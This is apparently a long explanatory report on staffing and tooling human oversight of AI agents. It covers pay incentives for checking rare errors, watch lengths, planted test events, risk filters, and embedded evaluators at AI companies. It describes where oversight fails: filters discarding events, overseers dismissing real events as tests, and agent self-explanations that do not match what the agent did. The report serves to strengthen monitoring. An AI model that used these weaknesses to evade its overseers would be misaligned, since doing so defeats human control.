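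A trial period on the job is a better basis for choosing overseers. If a new overseer must catch at least 21 of 30 planted test events, about 6% of people who really catch 80% of such events would fail by bad luck, and about 18% of those who catch only 60% would pass. However, 30 events in a few weeks is unusually many, and people on trial know that someone is judging them. So a trial can show who is unable to do the job, but it can't show who will stay alert after eight months. Employers would have to keep measuring after the trial and let people move to other work without disgrace if their results get worse. This doesn't help with users who approve their own agents' actions, because nobody selects them.

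### Why better AI makes checking more expensive

Even a suitable overseer needs a reason to check carefully. Suppose the employer pays a bonus b for each error caught. The AI makes an error in a share ε of cases, checking finds it with probability q, and checking one case costs the overseer k in time and effort. The expected reward for checking a case is εqb, so a person who cares only about money will check only if:

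b ≥ k/(εq)

If a check takes $10 worth of effort and finds 80% of errors, the bonus for finding an error must be at least $1,250 to cover the average effort when one case in 100 contains an error. The minimum rises to $125,000 when one case in 10,000 contains an error, and to $12.5 million when one in a million does.

The employer pays these bonuses so rarely that the expected cost stays at $10 a case. But an overseer who checks 50 cases a day would earn the $125,000 bonus only about once every 250 working days, and the $12.5 million bonus about once a century. Few people would do dull work on those terms. The bonus would also tempt overseers to report everything, unless false alarms carried a penalty, and even to let an agent get into trouble so that they could catch it.

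Employers more often pay for correct results, which becomes extremely expensive when errors are rare. If one case in 10,000 contains an error, an overseer who approves everything is right 99.99% of the time. Checking raises the chance of a correct result by only εq, or 0.008 percentage points. To make that worth $10 of effort, the employer would have to pay $125,000 for every correct case, or more than $6 million a day for 50 cases.

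Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) treats Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a more general one. In this model, the employer cannot see the worker's effort, e. Effort costs the worker c(e), and each extra unit costs at least as much as the last. When the AI is wrong, the worker corrects it with probability q(e), which rises with effort, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The worker knows the AI's error rate and the pay rule, and chooses e to maximise expected pay minus the cost of effort. Pay cannot be negative.

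If the worker gets R for each correct result and is indifferent to risk, the expected payoff is:

R[1 − ε(1 − q(e))] − c(e)

The worker adds effort until the extra pay no longer makes up for the extra effort, which happens when Rεq′(e) = c′(e), where primes denote derivatives with respect to effort. This gives R = c′(e)/[εq′(e)], so to keep effort fixed as the AI improves, pay must rise in proportion to 1/ε.

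Yin and colleagues then prove that any rule that bases pay only on which results are correct requires higher pay as the AI's errors become rarer. This includes rules that use random spot checks, thresholds or comparisons between workers. But the guaranteed increase is much smaller than under the simple rule. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, the minimum pay grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/ε. Moving from one error in 100 to one in 10,000 multiplies pay by 100 under the simple rule, but only doubles this lower limit. The true minimum may be higher. The theorem doesn't cover bonuses for caught errors, because they also require the employer to know when the AI was wrong.

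The model's weakest assumption is that overseers check only because they are paid to. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants had little at stake but still did some checking of their own on nearly every task with a silent defect. Some overseers would also check because a serious event could hurt people, or because they take pride in the work. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, which summarises Bastani and Cachon's research for managers, argues that professional norms are not enough when the AI rarely fails. That seems likely over a long tour, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Motivation also has limits, as the wartime radar crews showed.

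### Testing the remedies

To reduce the necessary bonus, k/(εq), a remedy has to lower k, raise q or raise ε. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends making inspection faster and easier, for example with AI tools that help people audit other AI. Cutting a ten-minute check to one minute would lower the bonus tenfold, but if the AI system also became 100 times more reliable, the bonus would still be ten times higher than it was originally.

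Directing people to the cases most likely to be wrong can do far more. At the rate in Anthropic's incident search, one in 120 million, the smallest bonus would be $1.5 billion. In the filtered review queue, it would be about $4,700, on the generous assumption that one trajectory in 375 contains a serious event. The Wharton summary similarly advises companies to prefer AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others. But it also describes modern AI as failing "rarely, but unpredictably", and a filter can't direct people to failures it doesn't detect.

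A stranger idea is to use a worse AI so that people stay engaged. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes a model by the economist Susan Athey in which an employer may do best with an AI whose results its workers dislike, because they then make an effort to overrule it. This could suit a business decision, but it is a poor way to prevent serious events. If an AI fails in one case in 100 and its overseers catch 80% of the failures, 20 failures in every 10,000 cases still get through. An AI that fails once in 10,000 cases lets through only one, even if its overseers catch nothing. At those catch rates, the worse AI lets through fewer failures only if it fails less than five times as often as the better one.

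Employers could also correct workers' beliefs about the AI. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited time among projects. Workers who overrate the AI withdraw too much effort, so over some range a more capable system produces worse results. Correcting their beliefs fixes this problem, but if the AI really does fail only once in a million cases, knowing that will not make anyone check more.

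By the same formula, checking a case costs k and prevents expected harm of εq times the damage from one error, so checking every case isn't always worth paying for. In the $10 example, with one error in 10,000 cases, checking pays for itself only if an error does more than $125,000 of damage. Checking every case can therefore be worthwhile when an error could cause a serious event, but not when it would only produce a badly formatted report.

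It is probably sensible to pay overseers who watch for serious events a good salary for their hours, with no bonus for the number of cases they clear. Yin and colleagues would add a bonus for catching planted errors, whose frequency the employer controls. Threatening to dismiss anyone who misses a serious event would be cheaper, and losing a good job might well matter as much as $125,000. But such threats can encourage cheating, as happened among the missile officers at Malmstrom, who cheated on proficiency tests when one bad result could end a career.

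### Who gains when the work is approved

The calculations so far assume that the overseer has nothing to lose by raising an alarm. Someone whose own deadline or bonus depends on the AI's work does. Suppose each alarm costs that person s, whether or not it is justified, and that they report a share F of harmless cases. Checking is then worthwhile for them only if:

b ≥ s + [k + (1 − ε)Fs]/(εq)

With the earlier figures, a 1% false-alarm rate and a loss of $500 per alarm, the smallest bonus rises from $125,000 to about $188,000. Nearly all of the increase comes from false alarms, which outnumber correct reports by about 125 to 1. The overseer can avoid these losses by reporting less, which adds to the incentive to use the strict criterion that people already adopt when failures are rare.

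Overseers are under less pressure to let an agent keep running if they don't bear the loss from a false alarm. A company could have them report to a manager who isn't responsible for the product's launch date, and set their pay and promotion without asking the team whose agent they stopped. It could also charge the cost of time lost to false alarms to a central budget, so that colleagues have less reason to complain about them.

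An independent overseer usually knows less about what the work was supposed to do than the user who requested it, and might never notice that a billing program ignored refunds. It therefore makes sense to let users approve ordinary tasks and send only dangerous actions, such as deleting shared data or switching off permission checks, to someone with no stake in the result. That person still needs enough technical knowledge to understand the request and enough authority to refuse it when a senior colleague is waiting.

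## How long should a watch last, and how often should overseers change posts?

Overseers get tired even when they are well paid and have no stake in the result, so a good schedule has to limit fatigue within a watch, protect sleep over days and weeks, and keep people sharp over a tour of many months. These aims can conflict. For example, changing overseers often keeps people fresh but creates more handovers, where information can get lost.

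### Minutes and hours

Mackworth's volunteers recovered completely after half an hour's rest, but giving people half an hour off for every half-hour at the screen doubles the number a post needs. Shorter breaks require fewer people but seem to help less. In 2022 Albulescu and colleagues combined experiments on breaks of ten minutes or less. People felt more energetic and less tired afterwards, by about 0.36 and 0.35 standard deviations. Their performance improved by only 0.16 standard deviations, a difference that could have been due to chance. Performance improved more after longer breaks, and people doing the most draining mental work seemed to need more than ten minutes.

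Switching to another task may also help. Ariga and Lleras reported in 2011 that people's performance on a vigilance task declined unless they briefly broke off to do a memory test. But Helton and Russell found in 2015 that people recovered best when they had nothing to do, so an overseer who spends every break answering messages may benefit less from the breaks.

The benefit of a break probably fades within a couple of hours. Tucker, Folkard and Macdonald (2003) studied a car factory where staff had a break after every two hours of work. The risk of injury was about twice as high in the last half-hour before a break as in the first half-hour after one. This is only a rough guide for people who read transcripts, because the study measured injuries on an assembly line rather than missed signals.

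*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) limits how long airport security staff screen cabin baggage by X-ray. They should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. The limit applies only when images arrive without interruption.

The evidence for the 20-minute limit is weak. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) describe it as a precaution without a clear empirical basis. They gave airport screeners a simulated 60-minute task. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked without breaks. Performance didn't decline in either group, and the breaks made no difference.

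Because an hour in a simulation differs from a normal working day, the same research group then studied screeners at work for four months in Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*. The screeners inspected images for up to an hour at a time in a room away from passengers. CASRA (2023), a Swiss centre for research on airport security, drew the more cautious conclusion from the results that 30 to 40 minutes seems feasible if screeners can stop early when their concentration fades.

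*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* provides a much larger test, with 360 experts who read mammograms from more than a million women. As they worked through up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, they got faster, and the share of cancers they caught did not change significantly. The estimate doesn't rule out some decline, though. If the trend was steady, the odds of detecting a cancer could have fallen by as much as a fifth over those 200 cases, or risen by about 3%.

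These experts found cancer in about one woman in 120, so they had more to find than most AI overseers do. But like the reviewers of flagged transcripts, they could spend as long as they wanted on each case. For that kind of work, a strict 20-minute limit looks unnecessary, and a watch of 40 minutes to an hour is reasonable if people are free to stop early. For people who have to keep up with an agent in real time, half an hour is a safer limit.

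### Days and weeks

Two decades after operators slept on the night shift at Peach Bottom, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted binding limits on working hours. The 2008 rules covered control room operators, guards and other staff whose fatigue could endanger a plant. They could work at most 16 hours in any 24, 26 hours in any 48, and 72 hours in any seven days. They needed at least ten hours off between shifts, or eight when a crew was changing shift patterns, and at least one 34-hour break in every nine days. The rules also required a minimum number of days off, but from 2011 a plant could instead keep each person's average to 54 hours a week. Managers could waive the limits only for safety or security reasons, after a supervisor had assessed the person face to face.

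These limits rule out the worst schedules but do not guarantee a good one. An operator could work from six in the morning until ten at night, come back at eight the next morning and work another ten hours. The rules also do not limit how long someone can watch a panel without a break. An AI company could follow all of them and still have exhausted overseers.

Night work is risky even when the hours are short. In 2003, Folkard and Tucker combined studies of industrial accidents and injuries and found that the risk was about 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. The risk also rose over successive nights and was about 36% higher on the fourth night than on the first. If a company must cover the night from one office, two nights in a row are therefore better than a full week.

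People are poor judges of how much lost sleep has affected them. Van Dongen and colleagues had volunteers spend only six hours a night in bed for two weeks. By the end, they lapsed on the Psychomotor Vigilance Test about as often as people who had missed a whole night's sleep, but they felt only slightly sleepy. Crew member f in Mars-500 noticed his own difficulties, but a manager can't count on overseers to notice theirs.

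Shorter shifts mean more handovers, and a bad handover can be deadly. In 1988 the night shift on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died.

Bhabra and colleagues (2007) measured how much information was lost as doctors passed on details of 12 fictional patients through five successive handovers. When the doctors relied on speech alone, 2.5% of the information survived, compared with 85.5% when they took notes and 99% when they also had a printed sheet. In a larger study of nine hospitals, Starmer and colleagues (2014) found that medical errors fell by 23% after staff adopted a structured handover. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements at the hospitals may explain part of the drop.

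A printed sheet works well for facts that everybody knows are important, but overseers are more likely to fail to pass on a weak suspicion. In the earlier example, one odd command left the odds at about 1,000 to one against a serious event. A second, independent clue of the same strength would bring them down to 100 to one, and a third to ten to one. But if three overseers on successive watches each see one clue and mention it to nobody, each will think the odds are 1,000 to one against. The handover log should therefore include things that seemed odd but did not justify an alarm.

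The nuclear rules let plants exclude handover time from the limits on working hours, so a careful handover did not use up an operator's permitted time. An AI company could do something similar by paying for an overlap between shifts without expecting overseers to complete any cases during it.

### Months

Researchers have looked for a slump in the third quarter of a tour but have not found one. A reliable low point at a certain stage would strengthen the case for a fixed tour length. Managers have to weigh what people learn in a long tour against the bad habits they pick up.

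Auditors offer some evidence, because they also look for rare, well-hidden problems in organisations they know well. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that fraudulent financial reporting was more common in the first three years of an audit firm's work for a client, and no more common when the relationship was long. Companies with something to hide may change auditors more often, and a firm can replace its staff while keeping the client, so the study doesn't show that individuals should stay for years. It still gives a reason not to move people as soon as they understand the system.

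Long service can also make people pay less attention to a system they trust, as the drone volunteers did by their second session. Without measurements from AI overseers over months, any tour length is a guess. It makes sense to give overseers a known end date, which may have helped the Mars-500 crew recover their energy, and to move them earlier if their results get worse. Mitchell and colleagues propose a break, a rotation or retraining when overseers miss planted errors.

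Overseers may also lose the skill to recognise mistakes. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

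That is a loss of about a fifth of their detections, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the three months afterwards, 734 of them with AI, compared with 795 before. Even with the AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the rate before AI was introduced. Loss of skill could explain this only if it outweighed the AI's help within three months. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered both figures.

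A smaller study of pilots gives a better idea of which skills fade. In 2014 Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a simulator with less and less automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument, which are all closer to an overseer's work than flying by hand is.

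*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that people who oversee AI need structured practice without it, as pilots do without the autopilot, and that their employers should require it. Mitchell and colleagues make the same proposal and would also rotate people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Neither work includes a trial showing that such practice preserves people's ability to catch errors. The practice requires few resources, though, and it can also reveal declining skill, since a programmer who regularly writes code by hand will notice if it is getting harder. For a transcript reviewer, practice could mean reading complete logs without the monitor's flags or summaries and then comparing notes.

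### Overseers inside the organisation they watch

People who work inside an organisation for a long time may come to share its view of what is normal. Bank regulators know this problem because they station examiners inside the largest banks. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. One employee told him of seeing "capture", meaning deference to the bank, set in within three weeks on the job.

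The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, has long replaced the lead examiner at a large bank about every five years. Rotation at that pace will not prevent capture if capture can set in within weeks, but it limits how long a captured examiner stays in charge and brings in someone who may question what their predecessor accepted. A separate US law bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave the regulator, from taking a paid job at a bank they had recently been responsible for examining.

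Anthropic itself made the comparison with bank examiners in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In October it gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own risk staff's. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. In November OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

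Some stays at OpenAI are far shorter than a bank examiner's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work there for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay starting in early December, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027. Both stays are too short for a five-year rotation rule to matter, but long enough for the deference Beim heard about, which could develop in three weeks.

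The hope of being invited back is probably a bigger threat to these evaluators' independence than familiarity. By law, a bank cannot turn its examiners away. But OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and has not yet settled the details of the follow-up, so the six weeks are partly a trial period for Transluce. Transluce has some protection, since it takes no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests the company declined. OpenAI's independent safety committee will also receive Transluce's findings without redactions.

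Jobs are another source of pressure. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the independence standard that Transluce will use to document its working conditions, arguing that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it cannot stop companies from using future access as leverage. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the standard, says evaluators should not be owned by AI companies, do other significant business with them or accept rewards that depend on their findings, but a researcher hoping for a job at the company could meet all of those conditions.

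It can also be hard to tell an evaluator from a supplier. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the work of Goodfire, one of the four organisations, looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Short stays also give assessors less time to learn where to look, and restrictions on contact make this worse. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, notes that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen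 the relationships over time.

A better arrangement would set separate terms for the evaluating organisation and its staff. The organisation could have guaranteed access for several years, so that it could write a harsh report without losing its next invitation. Its staff could rotate every year or two, with overlapping terms, and wait a year before taking a job at the company.

### A rota for one post

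Suppose a company needs somebody to watch its agents live, with the power to stop them, from 07:30 to 21:00 every day. Outside those hours the agents wait. Two overseers work from 07:30 to 14:30 and two from 14:00 to 21:00, and each pair takes turns at the screen.

This makes 28 seven-hour shifts a week. If each person works five shifts a week and is absent 15% of the time, as in the earlier staffing calculation, seven people can cover an average of 29.75 shifts a week. The spare 1.75 shifts are just enough for each person to spend half a shift every two weeks on unassisted practice.

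| Part of the rota | What rests on evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes at the screen, then 30 minutes away | In Mackworth's experiment, people declined after half an hour and recovered with rest. | Baggage screeners lasted longer, so 30 minutes may be too cautious. |
| Ten minutes of real rest in each half-hour away, then alarms or other work | Complete rest restores attention better than another task. | The split between rest and work is a guess. |
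| No night shifts | Accidents are more common at night, and people do worse in their biological night. | The company must decide that it can afford to pause its agents. |
| A 30-minute overlap with a written log, including weak suspicions | Written handovers preserve far more information than speech. | The evidence comes from hospitals, and nobody has tested the length of the overlap on AI overseers. |
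| Half a shift of unassisted practice every two weeks | Doctors' unassisted detection fell after they began working with AI, though perhaps for other reasons. | The amount of practice, and whether it works, are unknown. |
| A 21-month tour, with one person replaced every three months | Nothing supports this particular length. | It keeps experienced people in the team and regularly adds a newcomer. |
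| An earlier move if someone's detection gets worse | Differences between people were large and lasting in Mars-500. | The company must choose the threshold and make moving free of disgrace. |

The company should test the length of the watch first. With 30-minute watches, overseers change places 26 times a day, and each time the outgoing overseer may fail to pass on a half-formed suspicion. Hour-long watches would cut the changes to 13 a day. If overseers catch as many planted test events in the second half-hour as in the first, the longer watch is better.

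## Which tools help overseers notice a rare failure?

A company has to know what its overseers miss to find out whether an hour-long watch is too long or whether someone's detection has got worse. Serious events are too rare to show this. Airports have the same problem with bombs and guns, so they add fake ones to the X-ray images that screeners check.

### How airports plant fake threats

Airports use a technique called threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. It does this for 1% to 4% of bags, choosing the item and its position at random. Screeners know that the system is running but not which images it has altered.

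A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately reveals whether the threat was a fake. If it was, the fake disappears and the screener examines the bag again, because it could also contain a real one. If it was not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe a further message that appears when a screener fails to spot a fake in time. Many countries require airports to use the system, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

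Planted threats make targets more common, which should counter people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. They also give screeners feedback and let employers measure performance. If an overseer catches 45 of 50 planted test events, the estimated hit rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. Without planted events, a year with no real events would give no estimate of the hit rate.

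Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many fakes it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Their measure, reliability, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. If a test has reliability r₁, a test k times as long has reliability:

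r₂ = kr₁ / [1 + (k − 1)r₁]

Doubling the number of fakes to 200 therefore raises reliability to 0.82. Buser and colleagues advise reaching at least 0.8 before a score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.7 took 93 fakes in the first six months and 189 in the last six, because the screeners had improved and most now scored so well that their scores differed little.

Screeners' scores on fake threats are useful only if they predict performance on real ones. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real weapons and dummy bombs through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of them. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the fakes was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. An earlier study by another group found a link in one dataset but not in a second, so this much larger result is reassuring. But screeners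 caught a larger share of the fakes than of the covert items, so a 90% score on fakes does not mean that a screener would stop 90% of real threats.

The airport planted threats in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, an overseer who reads 50 cases a day would see about three planted events every two days and need about 70 working days to see 100. Overseers could keep up that pace with short cases but not with long transcripts. In a queue of 50 trajectories a week, like Anthropic's, the same rate gives the whole team about 75 planted events a year, which is enough to measure the team's hit rate but too few to rank its members.

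### Do planted events improve detection?

Planted events are better supported as a way to measure detection than as a way to raise it. Average scores at the airport rose over the four years, but training, experience and better hiring could all have contributed. The airport also replaced as few as a tenth of the fakes each year, so screeners may have learned to recognise particular ones.

Laboratory experiments give a better test. In studies that Caruso and colleagues describe, Jeremy Wolfe's group had people search for rare targets in long blocks, separated by short bursts in which targets were common. People were told whether each answer was right only during the bursts. They became more willing to report a target and stayed that way after targets became rare again, probably because they used the bursts, their only source of feedback, to judge how common targets were.

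An overseer could start each watch with ten minutes of practice cases, half of them serious, and be told the correct answer after each one. Nobody has tested whether the benefit would last for months. Overseers would soon learn that the practice cases were nothing like the real queue, and might stop carrying their expectations from one to the other. Overseers who are more willing to report also raise more false alarms. In the earlier worked example, raising the hit rate from 70% to 90% meant about ten times as many false reports.

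Researchers have also tested false feedback. When Schwark and colleagues told volunteers that some of their correct dismissals had been misses, the volunteers found more of the rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, from 2025, also reports a benefit. Employers should not give overseers false feedback, because an overseer who discovered the lie would have good reason to ignore honest feedback as well.

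Other attempts have been less successful. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that much of the research has found the effect hard to reduce. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 experiment, found that planting targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people check every image. Having two readers is a demanding comparison because the second catches some of what the first misses. Planted targets might still help a company that can afford only one reviewer per case.

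### Spotting the fakes and dismissing the real thing

One objection to planted events is that people learn to recognise them. Some fake threats in airport baggage scans do look wrong. A bomb may appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle when everything else in the tray is lined up.

In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested how much visual flaws make planted threats easier to find. They showed 83 screeners a set of 600 images from an airport's system, with and without the planted threat. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find, but those that passed through other objects were not, perhaps because people notice the overlap only after they have found the threat. About one image in six had the odd angle. The researchers estimate that without it, the airport's miss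 rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

Planting threats in bags that were too easy to search caused a larger distortion. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest bags, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. A real attacker would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so the average score overstates how well screeners would detect a real threat.

AI companies would face the same two problems. A planted transcript might mention a customer who does not exist, or contain a blatant theft of passwords when real failures look like ordinary work. But the companies have an advantage over checkpoints, where the screener can see the passenger's bag, so the software has to add the fake to that bag's image on the spot. A transcript reviewer has nothing to compare the transcript with, so staff can prepare whole transcripts in advance, check them for giveaways and discard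 the easy ones. In live monitoring, the software must also never carry out the planted command.

The more serious objection is that an overseer might dismiss a real event as a test. Suppose one case in 50 is a planted test and one in 10,000 is a real serious event. That makes 200 tests for every real event, so an overseer who assumes that an alarming transcript is a test will be right 99.5% of the time. Telling overseers to treat every case as real will not change their minds, because they are right that an alarming transcript is probably a test.

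The company can require overseers to respond to tests and real failures in the same way, so that believing a case is a test does no harm and guessing gains them nothing. The software reveals whether the case was a test only after the overseer reports it or pauses the agent.

The airport system works this way, but Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever meet fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the software indicates that it contains no fake. They therefore recommend frequent covert tests. An AI company could run a similar test by letting an agent cause real damage in a sealed copy of its systems, then following the overseer's report to see whether anyone acts on it. This would also test the steps after the report, where isolated crews' warnings can get lost.

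Overseers may resent the tests too. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2017), based on a two-year study of an Italian airport, describes how a change to its threat image projection system had unplanned effects that could increase workers' resistance.

### Letting software choose what people read

Planted events in an overseer's queue can't help the overseer notice a serious event that an automatic filter has already discarded. The filter may be a set of fixed rules, such as one that flags any command that deletes files, or another AI model that gives each action a risk score.

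A filter with the same accuracy as the overseer in the earlier worked example would pass on 90 of the 100 serious events in a million actions, along with 9,999 harmless actions. An overseer who checks 50 actions a day would need about 200 working days to read these, compared with 20,000 for the full million. Serious events would also be far more common in the filtered queue, which should make the overseer less likely to miss them.

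If the overseer catches 80% of the serious events in the queue, the filter and overseer together catch 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Of the 28 missed events, the filter discarded ten before a person could see them. A random check of 1,000 of the nearly 990,000 discarded actions would have only about a 1% chance of including one of those ten. The company can learn much more by planting test events before the filter as well as after it. If only 70 of 100 events planted before the filter get through, the filter has a problem that a more alert overseer can't fix.

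A filter can also draw attention to the wrong place. CASRA (2025) summarises an experiment with 112 trained screeners who used software that highlights possible explosives. When the software highlighted something harmless in a bag with a knife elsewhere in it, the screeners were less likely to find the knife. CASRA recommends that screeners inspect the entire image after every alarm. An overseer might similarly look into a flagged network request, find it harmless, and close the transcript without noticing that the agent deleted a colleague's files an hour later.

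Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. A transcript reviewer, for example, could read an unmarked transcript before seeing the filter's explanation. Some experimental evidence supports the idea. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think before accepting it, though they liked those versions less. Doing this for every case would take too long, but a reviewer could do it for one case in ten.

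### When more review makes things worse

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that setting a filter to flag more cases can reduce safety, because every extra case uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Turan bases this argument on a simulation, not a study of people.

The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing software or deleting a folder. Turan judged 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score. Actions that score at or above a threshold go to a simulated reviewer, and the agent carries out the rest without asking. The chance that the reviewer makes the right decision about a dangerous action is:

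r(ℓ) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)]

Here ℓ is the number of cases reviewed so far, and C is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. When C is 25, the reviewer is right every time for the first 25 cases, 60% of the time by the 45th, and only 20% of the time from the 65th on.

The table shows what share of the dangerous actions got through, counting both those that needed approval and those the agent should never take.

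| Cases before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each row, reviewing everything was worse than reviewing about two-thirds. Turan acknowledges that this follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. If they tired much more slowly, reviewing everything could be safest. Expert mammogram readers showed no significant loss of detection over as many as 200 women's images, while the simulated reviewer's detection collapses within 40 cases of reaching capacity.

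The other assumptions are also unrealistic. Two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, while the real rate may be one in thousands or millions. The reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh and never recovers from fatigue, because the model has no breaks. The model also has only one reviewer. By the same formula, five reviewers who can each handle 25 actions could split all 125 and miss nothing.

The simulation is therefore a poor guide to how many cases to send. It does show why a company should consider how many reviewers it has when choosing a filter's threshold. If cases arrive faster than the team can review them, the company has to raise the threshold, hire people or make the agents wait.

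Turan also had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The simulated reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less. If they also disagree, a company should use only planted events that its own experts agree are serious. Otherwise, it will mark overseers down for a difference of opinion.

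### Watching live, checking later and steering beforehand

The best tool also depends on when the person gets involved. Passi and Singh compare auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering the agent by setting its instructions and limits before it starts. Their comparison draws on fieldwork with biologists and computer scientists who were testing AI agents on ordinary laboratory tasks.

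An audit uncovered the clearest failure, a result the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer was within the permitted margin and would have passed a check of the final figures.

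But audits can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A person would need about half an hour to read them. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker but unreliable, because its account may not match what it did. Passi and Singh recommend software that lets people click on part of a result and see the steps that produced it.

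For live monitoring, the fieldwork suggests watching a few informative signs instead of a scrolling log. In another task, an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If one line did not rise as the other fell, something had gone wrong.

The plot could not reveal every error. One of the lab's programming languages counts from zero and the other from one, so an agent that moved data between them could shift every label by one frame, and the plot would still look plausible. The team also examined the results after its agents had finished, so this example shows what a useful live display might contain, but not how well people would use one under time pressure.

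Steering prevents some failures altogether. An agent without permission to delete files cannot delete the wrong ones, even if its overseer is not paying attention. Detailed instructions are less dependable, because people can only write them to prevent failures they have thought of. The biologists debated whether to give agents only a goal and some data, or to spell out the intermediate steps as well. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with the detailed instructions, but they cost more to run and someone had to write them.

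| | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Steering beforehand | It rules out known dangers without relying on anyone's attention. | People have to foresee the failure. |
| Live monitoring | A person can stop the agent before a small error grows. | The agent works faster than people can read. |
| Later audit | Reviewers can take their time and examine the method. | The damage may already be done. |

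### Should anyone watch continuously?

Passi and Singh think systems should alert people at the right moments "without requiring users to continuously monitor an agent's working". Much of the evidence on attention supports them, since people lapse during long watches, miss rare targets and stop checking systems they trust. A person who watches an agent's output all day may add little protection while letting the company claim that a human was in control. Passi and Singh warn that such people take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing.

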